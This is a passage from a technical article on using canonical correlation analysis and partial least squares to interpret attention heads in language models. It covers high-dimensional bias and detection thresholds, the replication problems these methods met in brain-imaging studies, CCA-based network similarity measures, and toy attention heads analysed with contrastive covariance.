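Below this threshold, the largest sample correlation tends to the same limit as it would if the views were unrelated. The estimated directions are no use either. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, expected them to be nearly perpendicular to the true directions. Pu, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Sample Canonical Direction Alignment in High-Dimensional Spiked CCA*, proved for Gaussian data that the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions tends to zero.

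Above the threshold, the sample correlation is too high. Its square tends to

ρ²(1 − c1 + c1/ρ²)(1 − c2 + c2/ρ²)

which always exceeds ρ² unless ρ is 1. When both views have the same size, so that c1 = c2 = c, the sample correlation is simply ρ(1 − c) + c/ρ. The formula that Pu and colleagues give for the angle θ between the estimated and true directions, measured in whitened coordinates, also becomes short:

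tan²θ = c(1 − ρ²)/((1 − c)ρ² − c)

The table applies these formulas to queries and keys of 128 numbers and to token vectors of 4,096. The last two columns show the results if the true correlation is 0.5.

| Variables in each view | Independent observations | Largest chance correlation | Detection threshold for ρ | Sample correlation when ρ = 0.5 | Error in direction when ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
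| 128 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 46° |
| 128 | 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 11° |
| 128 | 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 4° |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 90° |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 21° |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 6° |

With 128 variables and 1,000 observations, CCA gives 0.69 when the true correlation is 0.5 and 0.67 when there is none. With token vectors and 10,000 observations, a true correlation of 0.5 cannot be detected, because CCA gives 0.98, the value expected by chance. A simulation by Bao and colleagues shows how the threshold affects several real correlations at once. The views had 500 and 1,000 variables, with 5,000 observations, and the four true squared correlations were 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16. The squared estimates for the first three were about 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54. The fourth was just under the threshold of 0.17, and its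 squared estimate was 0.50, the chance limit.

A researcher can partly undo the bias. Bykhovskaya and Gorin suggest comparing the histogram of squared correlations with the Wachter distribution, selecting any that lie clearly outside it, and solving the bias formula for ρ². This also gives an estimate of the angle. They applied the method to 521 weekly returns of 80 cyclical and 80 non-cyclical stocks, where three pairs lay clearly outside the distribution. The correction lowered the strongest squared correlation from 0.89 to 0.84, with an estimated angular error of 11°, and the third from 0.58 to 0.34, with an error of 38°. Their angles compare the projected values rather than the directions, so they don't depend on the units of measurement. In the first row of the table, this angle would be 44° instead of 46°.

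Token vectors are not Gaussian, but the Gaussian assumption can be relaxed. Ma and Yang (2022), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations*, proved that the same threshold holds for any covariance within each view and for other distributions, provided that extreme values are rare enough for the fourth moments to be finite. In one simulation by Bykhovskaya and Gorin, the two angles were 25.9° and 29.8°, close to the predicted 25.2° and 28.4°, even though the noise was so heavy-tailed that its third moment did not exist.

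The theory also assumes that only a few of the true correlations differ from zero, which is a bigger problem here. If a head's queries and keys have length 128, all 128 of their correlations may be nonzero. The Wachter distribution then no longer describes the histogram, and according to the review by Bykhovskaya and Gorin, no optimal method is known for correcting the estimates in that case. The theory fits token vectors better, since at most 128 of their 4,096 correlations can come from the head.

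Closely spaced correlations also need more data. According to Bykhovskaya and Gorin's 2026 analysis, a gap of δ between two squared correlations adds an error of order 1/(nδ²) to the estimates, where n is the number of observations. The two strong pairs in the earlier example have correlations of about 0.95 and 0.99. Their squares, computed before rounding, are 0.900 and 0.973, a gap of about 0.07. The 1/(nδ²) term is about 0.2 with 1,000 observations and 0.02 with 10,000, so a small sample may mix the two pairs even though both are far above the threshold.

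### How many observations a text provides

The n in these formulas is the number of independent observations, and token pairs are far from independent. The roughly half a million pairs in a 1,000-token passage come from only 1,000 queries and 1,000 keys. Pairing the same query with several keys repeats its row in the data and adds no information about how queries vary. If we weight pairs by attention, the cross-covariance reduces to a sum over queries, each multiplied by the attention-weighted average of its keys, so the passage contributes at most 1,000 terms.

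Those 1,000 terms are not independent either, because tokens in a document share a topic, an author and a format. Suppose that two queries from the same document correlate at r on a typical direction, that two selected keys also correlate at r, and that queries and keys are unrelated. The products that make up the sample covariance then correlate at r² within a document. With m observations per document, the variance of their average grows by a factor of

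1 + (m − 1)r²

and the effective number of observations shrinks by the same factor. Take 100 documents with 1,000 queries each, one selected key per query, and r = 0.2. The factor is about 41, so the nominal 100,000 observations are worth around 2,400. For queries and keys of length 128, this puts the largest chance correlation above 0.4 instead of at 0.07. The calculation is rough because it treats all directions alike. In real text, directions that carry the topic will be more alike within a document than directions that carry, say, a word's grammatical number, so chance pairs will tend to look like topics.

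No published theory seems to cover this situation fully. Bykhovskaya and Gorin extend their results to observations that are dependent in the signal or in the noise, but not both, and a passage of text has both kinds of dependence. The independence test in their review also requires observations that are at least uncorrelated.

Text is much cheaper to collect than brain scans, so a researcher can run a model over 100,000 unrelated documents and take one query from each, with one key sampled according to the head's attention weights. This satisfies the independence assumption almost exactly. It discards most of the queries the model computes, but those would have added much less information than the same number of independent queries.

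### Why PLS favours directions with high variance

When two projections are unrelated, their sample correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, whatever their units. Their sample covariance has a standard deviation of

σxσy/√n

where σx and σy are the standard deviations of the two projections. If there is no signal, the chance pairs from CCA can therefore point anywhere, while those from PLS point to wherever the views vary most.

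A single high-variance direction in one view can make PLS rank a chance correlation above a real one. Suppose we have 10,000 observations of 128 query variables and 128 key variables, all with a variance of 1 except for one query variable, which has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to the keys. Its covariance with each key variable will be about 10/√10,000 = 0.1 by chance. PLS can combine all 128 key variables into one direction whose covariance with this query variable is 0.1 × √128, or about 1.1. A real pair with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 has a covariance of only 0.5, so it ranks lower. With 100,000 observations, the false pair's covariance falls to about 0.36, and the real pair ranks first.

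In this example, the query direction would reappear in every new sample because its true variance is the highest, but the key direction paired with it would change each time. Someone who checked only the query direction would wrongly conclude that the pair was stable.

Léger and Chatelain (2025) prove a general version of this effect in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*. They model each view as a sum of components shared with the other view, components private to that view, and noise. A private component above a threshold strength produces its own leading pair, whose partner direction is an artefact of the noise. In the example above, their formula gives a threshold variance barely larger than that of the surrounding noise. More data weaken the false pair but hardly change the private variance needed to create one.

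They also find two distortions of real pairs. PLS finds directions that are tilted away from the true ones, even when the shared components correlate perfectly. When the correlation is imperfect, one shared component can produce two leading pairs, so a researcher may count two relations where there is one. This could well happen with a head, since the query only partly determines the selected key, even in the Gaussian model.

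Léger and Chatelain prove that PLS detects all the shared components whenever running PCA on each view separately does, and that PLS separates them more clearly from the noise. But this advantage depends on how strongly the components correlate. *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models* (Mergny and Zdeborová, 2025) shows that when the correlation is weak, PCA on one view can detect a signal that PLS misses, because noise in the second view obscures it. The paper also identifies conditions in which PLS fails to recover any signal although an ideal statistical method could.

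This preference for variance is a serious problem in transformers, because their token vectors often have *outlier dimensions*, a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. By the calculation above, such a coordinate can rank first in the PLS results even if the head does not use it. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance would correct for outliers in single coordinates, but not for a high-variance direction spread over many of them.

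Attention sinks cause a related problem. In many language models the sink is the first token, which often has an extreme vector. Suppose a head gives half its attention to a sink whose vector lies 40 units from those of the other keys. Among attention-weighted query-key pairs, the direction from the ordinary keys to the sink has a variance of at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 40² = 400, so PLS is likely to report it first. The resulting pair of directions is noise unless some property of the queries predicts when the head falls back on the sink. If one does, the pair describes something real about the head, but says little about which content the head looks for.

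The size of the sink's vector gives it no advantage in CCA, but CCA can still return a sink pair if the queries predict whether attention goes to the sink. A simple remedy for both methods is to leave the sink out and rescale the remaining attention weights so that they sum to one for each query. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the rescaled weights are the ones the head would have given without the sink. Rescaling makes queries whose attention went almost entirely to the sink count as much as any others, so a researcher may prefer to give them less weight.

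### The ridge path from CCA to PLS

CCA is unstable when some directions have little variance, because whitening divides by that variance and so magnifies the noise in it. The usual remedy is a *ridge penalty*, a constant κ added to every variance before whitening. The method then takes the SVD of

(Sxx + κI)^(−1/2) Sxy (Syy + κI)^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. With κ = 0, this is CCA. When κ is much larger than any variance in the data, the two outer factors are almost multiples of the identity, so the directions are those of PLS. Values in between give a continuous path from one method to the other.

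The penalty κ can determine which pair comes first. Suppose two candidate pairs are uncorrelated with each other. Pair A has a variance of 100 in both views and a correlation of 0.2. Pair B has a variance of 1 in both views and a correlation of 0.9. A pair with variance v in both views and correlation ρ has a strength of ρv/(v + κ), which gives the following values.

| Ridge penalty κ | Strength of A | Strength of B |
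|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.450 |
| 3.7 | 0.193 | 0.191 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.009 |

The two strengths are equal when 20/(100 + κ) = 0.9/(1 + κ), or κ ≈ 3.7. This example has no sampling error, so both pairs are real, and the penalty only determines which one the method returns first.

For an attention head, one reason to prefer B is that, if the Gaussian model holds, a pair with canonical correlation ρ contributes ρ²/(1 − ρ²) to the variance of the attention scores. This is about 0.04 for A and 4.3 for B. Any ridge penalty above 3.7 ranks A first, even though A contributes about a hundredth as much as B. The ridge can still be useful when there are few observations, because B may then be too noisy to estimate without it. But the ridge also favours high variance, which in this example favours the pair that contributes less to the scores.

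The value 3.7 is also specific to this example. If we multiply all the data by 10, every variance grows by a factor of 100 and the switch moves to a penalty of about 370. Basis freedom is a bigger problem. If we multiply B's query coordinate by 3 and divide its key coordinate by 3, its covariance is still 0.9 and every attention score stays the same, but its variances become 9 and 1/9 and the switch moves to a penalty of about 1.8. Two heads with identical attention could therefore give different leading pairs under the same penalty.

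### Reducing the number of variables first

Another common approach is to run PCA on each view and apply CCA to the leading components. With 10,000 independent observations, reducing token vectors from 4,096 variables to 100 components lowers the largest chance correlation from 0.98 to 0.20 and the detection threshold from 0.83 to 0.10.

But PCA selects components by variance alone. If a view contained only A and B, a rule that kept 99% of the variance would keep A and drop B, because A has 100 of the 101 units of variance. The later CCA step would yield a correlation of 0.2, and the pair with a correlation of 0.9 would be lost. A ridge penalty moves B down the list gradually instead of removing it outright.

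A better way to shorten the views is to use the head's own weights. Computing a query from a token vector already reduces 4,096 numbers to 128 and keeps exactly the part that the head can compare. In the Gaussian model, queries and keys give CCA the same true correlations as the full vectors, because all the canonical directions with nonzero correlations lie in the parts of the token vectors that W_Q and W_K read. With 10,000 observations, the chance correlation drops from 0.98 to 0.22. Basis freedom does not affect CCA without a penalty, so queries and keys are the better views for it, while PLS still needs the full token vectors.

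Li (2026), in *Adaptable Regularized CCA Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Random Vectors*, tests whether two views are related at all, combining a ridge penalty with PCA reduction and choosing the penalty from the data. This question is narrower than asking which pairs explain a head, and a penalty that makes a relation easy to detect may still rank the wrong pair first.

### Sparse CCA

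Sparse versions of CCA, such as the one in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* (2025), assume that only a few variables in each view have nonzero weights in the leading directions. The paper's method adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. It finished within a few minutes on a gene activity dataset, while other methods with theoretical guarantees had not finished after 12 hours.

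Assuming sparsity makes sense for genes, since a biological process may involve a few dozen of them and each has a name. It makes less sense for the coordinates of a query. A direction with one nonzero weight in one coordinate system may have 128 in another, and we cannot determine from the attention scores which system is right. The penalty would still make a sparse method return a short list of coordinates.

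Sparsity is more plausible if we first rewrite each token vector as a combination of features, as Kamath and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A head might well respond to only a few of many thousands of features, and a person could read a list that short. The result would then depend on how well the chosen features describe the model and on whether the relation is really sparse, which is not always the case in other fields. Bykhovskaya and Gorin found that most stocks in their leading pairs had positive weights of similar size, so a method that selected only a handful of stocks would have misdescribed what looked like a movement of the whole market.

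### What cross-validation can and cannot settle

Researchers often choose a penalty by cross-validation. They estimate the directions on one part of the data, measure the correlation between projections on the rest, and keep the penalty that gives the highest correlation there. This protects well against chance correlations, because directions fitted to noise in one set of documents should have a correlation near zero in another. The data have to be split by document, because splitting token pairs at random puts the same tokens and topics on both sides.

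The held-out correlation, however, underestimates the true one, because it equals the true correlation multiplied by the cosines of the two angular errors. In the first row of the earlier table, where the true correlation is 0.5 and both directions are off by 46°, CCA gives a correlation of 0.69 on the data it was fitted to and about 0.24 on new data. With 10,000 observations, the two figures are 0.52 and 0.48. A large gap between them is a sign that more data is needed before interpreting the directions.

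Cross-validation also cannot settle the choice between A and B. Both pairs are real, so both will reappear in new documents, A with a correlation of 0.2 and a covariance of 20, and B with 0.9 for both. Scoring penalties by held-out correlation favors B, while scoring them by held-out covariance favors A. The researcher has to decide first whether correlation, covariance or the contribution to attention scores is the right measure, and can then use cross-validation to find the penalty that scores best on that measure.

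Success on new text also doesn't show that the head is responsible for a pair. The "food goes with food" pair from the earlier example will correlate just as well in new recipes as in the old ones, so it would pass cross-validation under any penalty that kept it.

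## The record of CCA and PLS in brain imaging and in comparing networks

Brain researchers have already run into most of these problems. They use CCA and PLS to relate brain scans to test scores, symptoms or questionnaire answers, often with hundreds of variables and only a few hundred people. Several groups have since rechecked this work with simulations and larger datasets, and concluded that many of the published patterns are probably unstable. Machine learning researchers had similar problems when they used CCA to compare the layers of neural networks.

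### Simulated data with known answers

In real data nobody knows the true directions, so Helmer and colleagues simulated data in which they did. Each simulated dataset had two views and one true pair of directions, with a correlation that they could set. To compare datasets of different widths, they counted *samples per feature*, the number of observations divided by the total number of variables in both views. ("Feature" here means any measured variable, not a property that a model represents.)

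Typical brain studies have about 5 samples per feature. At this ratio, CCA often missed a real correlation, and the correlations it reported were too high. In the smallest samples, weight vectors from separate draws had an average similarity close to zero. Formulas from sampling theory agree with these results. With two equally large views and 5 samples per feature, the detection threshold is 0.33 and the largest chance correlation is 0.60. A study with this ratio would therefore report about 0.6 whether the true correlation was 0.3 or zero.

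PLS failed differently, in that its weights were often similar across small samples but far from the true ones, because they were biased towards the first principal component of each view. PLS loadings were extremely stable even in samples where their error was high. CCA's loadings had the same bias, though its weights didn't. This bias could mislead anyone who names a query direction by listing the properties that correlate with its projections. Those correlations are loadings, so in a small sample the list may describe whatever varies most among the queries.

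For a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature to reach 90% power and keep the errors in the correlation, weights, projections and loadings below 10%. PLS needed more. The bias formula leads to almost the same number. For two equally large views, CCA overstates the correlation ρ by less than 10% once there are more than

5(1 − ρ²)/ρ²

samples per feature. That is 51 for a correlation of 0.3, 15 for 0.5 and 495 for 0.1. A 10% error in the weights still allows an angle of 26° between the estimated and true directions.

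These simulations also used conditions favorable to both methods. The data were Gaussian, there was only one true pair, and its directions carried a fair share of the variance in each view. Helmer and colleagues expect later pairs to need more data than the first.

### Checks on real brains

Helmer and colleagues then turned to real data, using brain scans and behavioural measures from 948 young adults in the Human Connectome Project and 20,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. They reduced each view to 100 principal components, drew pairs of non-overlapping groups, and compared the weights from each pair. In UK Biobank, the weights became nearly identical as the groups grew to 10,000 people each, which is 50 samples per feature, and the correlation between the two views settled at about 0.5. In the Connectome data, the CCA weights had little in common even when each group held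 half the participants, although a permutation test on the full dataset was clearly significant.

The detection threshold can explain this combination. If the true correlation in the Connectome data was also about 0.5, it was above the threshold of 0.34 for a sample of all 948 people but just below the threshold of 0.52 for a sample of half of them. Even with everyone included, the estimated directions would be about 39° from the true ones.

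Helmer and colleagues also collected 100 CCA results from 31 publications on brain and behaviour. Most had fewer than 10 samples per feature. The number of samples per feature alone accounted for 83% of the variation in the reported correlations, even though the brain measures and behaviours varied. Most of the results were compatible with true correlations anywhere from 0 to about 0.5.

Psychiatric research has the same weakness. Vieira, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, reviewed 39 studies that used CCA or PLS. They rated 80% at high risk of bias because of too few samples per feature, and 68% because the researchers had tested the relation only on the data used to fit it. They also ran their own example on 842 Connectome participants, with 5 components of cortical thickness and 11 cognitive tests, or about 53 samples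 per feature. The correlation was 0.28 in the fitted data and 0.21 in held-out data, and weights from different subsamples had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. The subsamples overlapped because they came from the same 842 people, so independent studies would probably agree less.

### The disputed subtypes of depression

The best-known dispute began in 2017, when Drysdale and colleagues used CCA to look for subtypes of depression in 220 patients. *Canonical correlation analysis for identifying biotypes of depression* (Mihalik, Adams and Huys, 2020) describes how Drysdale's team started with more than 33,000 connections between brain regions, kept 178 that correlated with at least one of 17 symptoms, and ran CCA on those. The two leading pairs seemed to concern anxiety and anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. Clustering the patients along these two dimensions gave four "biotypes", and patients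 in one of them responded well to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure on 187 people with depression or anxiety, keeping 150 connections. The first two correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, and a standard significance test that ignored the selection of connections gave p < 0.0001. But when they shuffled the symptoms among the participants and repeated every step, including the selection, correlations this high were common even without any real relation (p = 0.64 for the first). In held-out participants, the two correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07. Leaving out a single person also changed the loadings greatly.

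The original team replied in *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, 2018). They accepted that CCA overfits as the number of variables grows, and added a ridge penalty. According to Mihalik and colleagues, this raised the median held-out correlation in the original patients from around 0 to 0.85. Grosenick and colleagues also argued that their patients were more severely ill and more alike than Dinga's, which should make real relations easier to find.

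The reply shows that regularization can recover a relation that plain CCA misses. Mihalik and colleagues point out that it leaves open whether the first pairs or the clusters can be reproduced, so it doesn't establish the original subtypes. They also doubt that milder illness explains Dinga's result, because plain CCA overfitted so badly that a real relation would have been hard to detect.

Their comment on the treatment results applies to attention heads too. If brain connectivity is related to treatment response at all, even arbitrary clusters of patients may respond differently, so a difference in response doesn't confirm those particular clusters. Similarly, changing a query along almost any direction the head reads will shift its attention somewhat, so an intervention supports a particular direction only if that direction does better than reasonable alternatives.

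### Reported correlations compared with chance

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, split 936 healthy young adults into random halves 1,000 times. With 50 components in each view, CCA found a correlation of about 0.89 between grey matter volume and 78 personal measures. The brain loadings from the two halves correlated at about 0.84. However, three of the measures (gender, height and weight) accounted for most of the relation. Without them, the correlation between grey matter volume and the personal measures fell to about 0.65, and the correlation between the loadings fell to about 0.32.

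Yang and colleagues conclude that CCA needs both a strong correlation and a high ratio of subjects to variables. They report that a ratio of almost 47 didn't help when the correlation was moderate, but they counted only the brain variables. Including the 50 behavioural components leaves fewer than 8 samples per feature, so this result doesn't contradict the advice to collect 50.

A high ratio of samples to features can still be too low for a weak relation. The study of more than 9,000 children described earlier had over 110 samples per feature, but its leading pair for behaviour problems did not reproduce. When Nakua, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behaviour relationships*, the preprint of that study, used seven cognitive tests in place of the problem scores, the leading pair was reproducible with both CCA and PLS.

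The Wachter formula helps explain these results. The table compares the largest correlation in each analysis with the value the formula predicts for unrelated views of the same size.

| Analysis | People | Variables in each view | Reported correlation | Expected by chance | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinga and colleagues, depression | 187 | 150 and 17 | 0.99 | 0.99 | No |
| Yang and colleagues, all measures | 468 | 50 and 50 | 0.89 | 0.62 | Yes |
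| Yang and colleagues, three measures removed | 468 | 50 and 50 | 0.65 | 0.62 | Weakly |
| Nakua and colleagues, behaviour problems | 9,191 | 68 and 11 | 0.13 | 0.12 | No |
| Nakua and colleagues, cognitive tests | 9,034 | 68 and 7 | 0.21 | 0.11 | Yes |

A correlation of 0.21 recurred while one of 0.99 did not, because only the first was well above chance. Anyone can make this comparison from three numbers before looking at any weights, though the formula is only approximate here because it assumes Gaussian data and many variables in both views. For the children's data, correcting for bias gives a true correlation of about 0.08 where the observed value was 0.13, and about 0.19 where it was 0.21.

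Nakua and colleagues also compared the two methods. For cognition, CCA and PLS found similar pairs. For behaviour problems, PLS linked fewer problems to a thinner cortex almost everywhere, while CCA gave a mix of positive and negative weights to both the behaviour and the cortical measurements. They conclude that the choice of measurements mattered more than the choice of method. Running both methods on an attention head is therefore a quick check. If the results disagree, the relation may be weak, or the pair with the largest covariance may differ from the one with the highest correlation.

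One view can also be stable while the other isn't. In another analysis of children's symptoms and brain connectivity, *Limited generalizability of multivariate brain-based dimensions of child psychiatric symptoms* reports fairly stable symptom loadings but unstable brain loadings. A researcher who looked only at the symptoms would have thought the result was reliable. Likewise, showing that the query side replicates for an attention head doesn't establish that the key side does.

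### Can a focused study use fewer people?

In 2022, Marek and colleagues argued that studies linking the whole brain to behaviour need thousands of participants. Critics replied that studies of a well-chosen group, in whom the relation is strong, could need only hundreds. Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40,514 people from UK Biobank in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*. They reduced measures of the brain's white matter and cognitive test scores to 20 components each, then related the two sets, always holding out half the people for testing.

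With 50 people, plain CCA gave a correlation of 1.00 in the data it was fitted to and −0.03 in the test data. With 20,257 people, the test correlation was 0.33. The test correlation became clearly higher than in shuffled data at 487 people, and the loadings became consistent at about the same size. These figures agree well with sampling theory, which predicts a test correlation of about 0.21 for a true correlation of 0.33 and 487 people. The observed averages at that size were 0.15 for healthy participants and 0.24 for people with a history of psychoactive substance use, with the full cohort mostly in between.

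The results from the substance-use group support the critics. It took 1,116 healthy participants to reach the correlation that this group reached with 487. This is because, when there is enough data for errors to be small, the number of observations needed for a given error in direction is roughly proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the true correlation, so doubling ρ cuts the requirement to about a quarter.

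But "hundreds" and "thousands" differ partly because the two groups used different criteria. Wang and colleagues tested whether their result beat shuffled data, and they had only 40 variables after reduction, so 487 people gave them about 12 samples per feature. Helmer and colleagues required errors below 10%. By the formula for direction, an estimate from 487 people would still be about 37° off if the true correlation were 0.33.

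The UK Biobank relation between white matter and test performance is replicable, but it may mostly reflect differences in age. Wang and colleagues chose not to remove the effect of age because earlier work had found that doing so reduces such correlations to almost zero. Older people differ from younger ones in both white matter and test performance, so CCA can find a reliable pair even if the brain measures barely predict performance among people of the same age. In an attention head, a token's position or the topic of its document could produce a correlation in the same way.

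Some results do carry over to new populations. In the preregistered study *The positive–negative mode link between brain connectivity, demographics and behaviour*, Goyal, Moraczewski and colleagues (2022) applied a published CCA procedure to an independent dataset of young people. The original work had found a single axis in adults, from favourable to unfavourable life circumstances and behaviour, and a matching pattern of brain connectivity. Goyal and colleagues report that the procedure was also effective in the younger group.

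Another option is to estimate less. Ji, Helmer and colleagues (2021) found in *Mapping brain-behavior space relationships along the psychosis spectrum* that CCA was not stable with 436 patients. They instead summarized the symptoms with five principal components and mapped the brain measures onto each component separately, which gave reproducible maps. Similarly, for an attention head, a researcher could choose a property of the query token in advance and estimate only the matching key direction. This needs far less data but can't reveal a property the researcher didn't think of.

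### CCA as a measure of similarity between networks

Machine learning researchers have used CCA to measure how similar a layer in one network is to a layer in another. They feed the same inputs to both networks and record each layer's activations in a table with one row per input, so the rows of the two tables are paired. CCA is attractive for this comparison because it ignores linear changes of coordinates, and neurons in one network need not match neurons in the other.

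Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known version in *SVCCA*. It runs an SVD on each layer's activations, keeps the directions that hold most of the variance (typically 99%), and averages the canonical correlations between the layers' remaining directions. They used it to follow networks during training and found that layers near the input settled earlier than later ones. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on Representational Similarity in Neural Networks with Canonical Correlation*, replaced the plain average with *projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA), which gives more weight to pairs whose projections account for more of the layer's activations. With it, they found that networks that generalized resembled each other more than networks that memorized random labels did.

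Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) raised a basic objection in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its activations for those inputs form a table with linearly independent rows, an invertible linear map can turn that table into any other of the same size with independent rows. A similarity score that ignores such maps therefore gives the same value for all these tables, whatever the networks have learned. With more inputs than neurons, the score can distinguish between layers, but chance correlations still raise it.

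Their alternative, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), ignores rotations and overall scale but not other linear maps. In its linear form, for centred activations X and Y, it is

CKA = ‖X'Y‖² / (‖X'X‖ · ‖Y'Y‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared singular values of X'Y, which PLS also decomposes. CKA is therefore a summary of PLS strengths, in the same way that SVCCA is a summary of canonical correlations, and a contest between them is close to a contest between PLS and CCA.

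Kornblith and colleagues compared similarity measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from a different random starting point. A good measure should match each layer of one copy to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for PWCCA and at most 15.1% for SVCCA. On transformer encoders, however, the CCA-based measures also did much better than chance, so their failure depends on the architecture.

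This result supports PLS less than it appears to. CKA matches layers well because retrained networks tend to share their high-variance directions, and CKA gives those the most weight. An attention head, however, may not use the directions in which token vectors vary most. Unlike CCA, CKA can also change when a head's queries and keys are written in a different but equivalent basis, so a CKA score for the queries of two heads would be partly arbitrary.

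Network comparison has its own problem with chance. Suppose we shuffle the rows of one table so that the inputs no longer match. If both layers have fewer neurons than there are inputs, and no neuron is redundant, the average squared canonical correlation is then

w/(n − 1)

on average over all shuffles, where w is the width of the wider layer. This holds for any distribution of activations. For layers of 512 neurons it is 0.51 with 1,000 inputs and 0.05 with 10,000, so wide layers look more alike than narrow ones even when they are unrelated. CKA has a chance level too, but it depends on the effective number of dimensions, which is small when a few directions dominate.

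Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by comparing each similarity score with scores from shuffled data. They re-examined the claim that large models come to represent the world in the same way, even when some learn from images and others from text. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared, while agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained.

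### What changes when the observations are tokens

Brain imaging studies rarely have enough participants, but there is plenty of text for studying attention heads. If the true correlation is 0.3, queries and keys of 128 numbers each require 12,800 independent observations, at 50 samples per feature. With one query per document, that is 12,800 documents, and a single run of the model over them supplies data for every head. Token vectors of 4,096 numbers require about 410,000 documents. If the true correlation is 0.1, the requirements rise to about 127,000 and 4 million documents. Collecting enough data is therefore quite feasible for a head's first pairs, but weak pairs in the full token vectors require much more computation.

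Studying every head at once can produce many false findings, a problem that a single brain study doesn't have on this scale. A model with 1,000 heads and 128 pairs per head yields 128,000 candidate pairs. If 1% of worthless pairs passed a test by chance, more than 1,000 could end up in a catalogue of what the heads search for. As the selection step in the depression study shows, researchers who pick out the most striking heads or pairs should repeat that selection inside each shuffled dataset, then test the selected heads or pairs on documents that weren't used to choose them.

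The argument for focused studies also applies to attention heads. A head that tracks opening brackets will show a stronger relation in computer code than in novels, so code should need fewer samples. The resulting pair describes the head's behaviour on code, and the head may behave differently on novels. Researchers can also write sentences in which a word's grammatical role varies while its position and topic stay the same, a kind of control that brain studies lack for variables such as age, which can't be assigned to people.

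## Toy attention heads whose features are known

Even when researchers write a sentence carefully, they don't know how the model represents the properties in it. Two groups avoided this problem by training small attention heads on artificial tokens whose hidden properties they had chosen, then comparing the directions they recovered with the correct ones. Both groups used the SVD rather than CCA or PLS, but a little algebra shows what those two methods would have found.

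### A retrieval task with two hidden variables

Lee and colleagues gave a single head 16 tokens, each carrying one of ten labels, called its *payload*. A separate "selector" token, which matches one of the 16, supplies the query. The head has to attend to the matching token and report its payload.

The match depends on two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂. In one version of the task they are lists of random signs, such as (1, −1, 1), with r₁ signs in z₁ and r₂ in z₂. In the other version they are lists of normally distributed numbers. Fixed random matrices turn them into token vectors:

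token = A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + payload + noise

selector = B₁z₁ + B₂z₂ + noise

The selector has the same z₁ and z₂ as its target, but the matrices differ, so the two vectors don't look alike. The head has to learn which query-side directions correspond to which key-side directions, and CCA and PLS are methods for finding this kind of correspondence.

Token vectors had 32 dimensions, and the heads' queries and keys had 8 or 16. The hidden variables had 2 to 6 dimensions each for the smaller heads and 4 to 12 for the larger ones. The heads reached 99% accuracy, except for the smaller heads with continuous variables, which reached only about 85%. This may be partly because a dot product depends on a key's magnitude as well as how well it matches the query, and continuous variables make some keys much larger in magnitude than others.

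### Contrastive covariance step by step

Contrastive covariance is a way to find where the head carries z₁. Each query is paired with two keys, one with the same z₁ as the query and one with a different z₁. Both keys have the same randomly drawn z₂. The contrastive covariance is ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻, where C⁺ is the average of qk' over the matched keys and C⁻ is the average over the mismatched ones.

The last step is an SVD of ΔC. The estimate of r₁ is the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 99% of the total for all of them. The top r₁ left singular vectors span the subspace in which queries carry z₁, and the top r₁ right singular vectors span the corresponding subspace for keys. Repeating the procedure with z₁ and z₂ swapped locates the subspaces for z₂.

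To see why the difference isolates z₁, substitute the formulas for the tokens into qk'. The noise averages out, and so does the payload, because it is unrelated to the query. Four kinds of product remain:

- The query's z₁ with the key's z₂ averages zero, because the two are independent and have mean zero.
- The query's z₂ with the key's z₁ averages zero for the same reason.
- The query's z₂ with the key's z₂ has the same average in C⁺ and C⁻, because both keys share z₂, so it cancels.
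- The query's z₁ with the key's z₁ differs between C⁺ and C⁻, so it survives.

For matched keys, the average of z₁z₁' is the identity matrix. For continuous variables with independent mismatches, the corresponding average is zero. For signs it is slightly negative. All 2^r₁ possible lists of signs add up to zero, so the lists other than z₁ have an average of −z₁/(2^r₁ − 1). In both versions the result is

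ΔC = c (W_Q B₁)(W_K A₁)'

where c is 1 for continuous variables and 2^r₁/(2^r₁ − 1) for signs, or 8/7 for a list of three. The columns of W_Q B₁ are the directions in which queries carry z₁, and the columns of W_K A₁ are the directions in which keys carry it.

This formula holds for any weights, including those of an untrained head. A head with random weights and at least r₁ dimensions would almost certainly give a matrix of rank r₁ too, so a correct rank doesn't show that the head uses z₁ to decide where to attend.

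### Rank recovery and swapped keys
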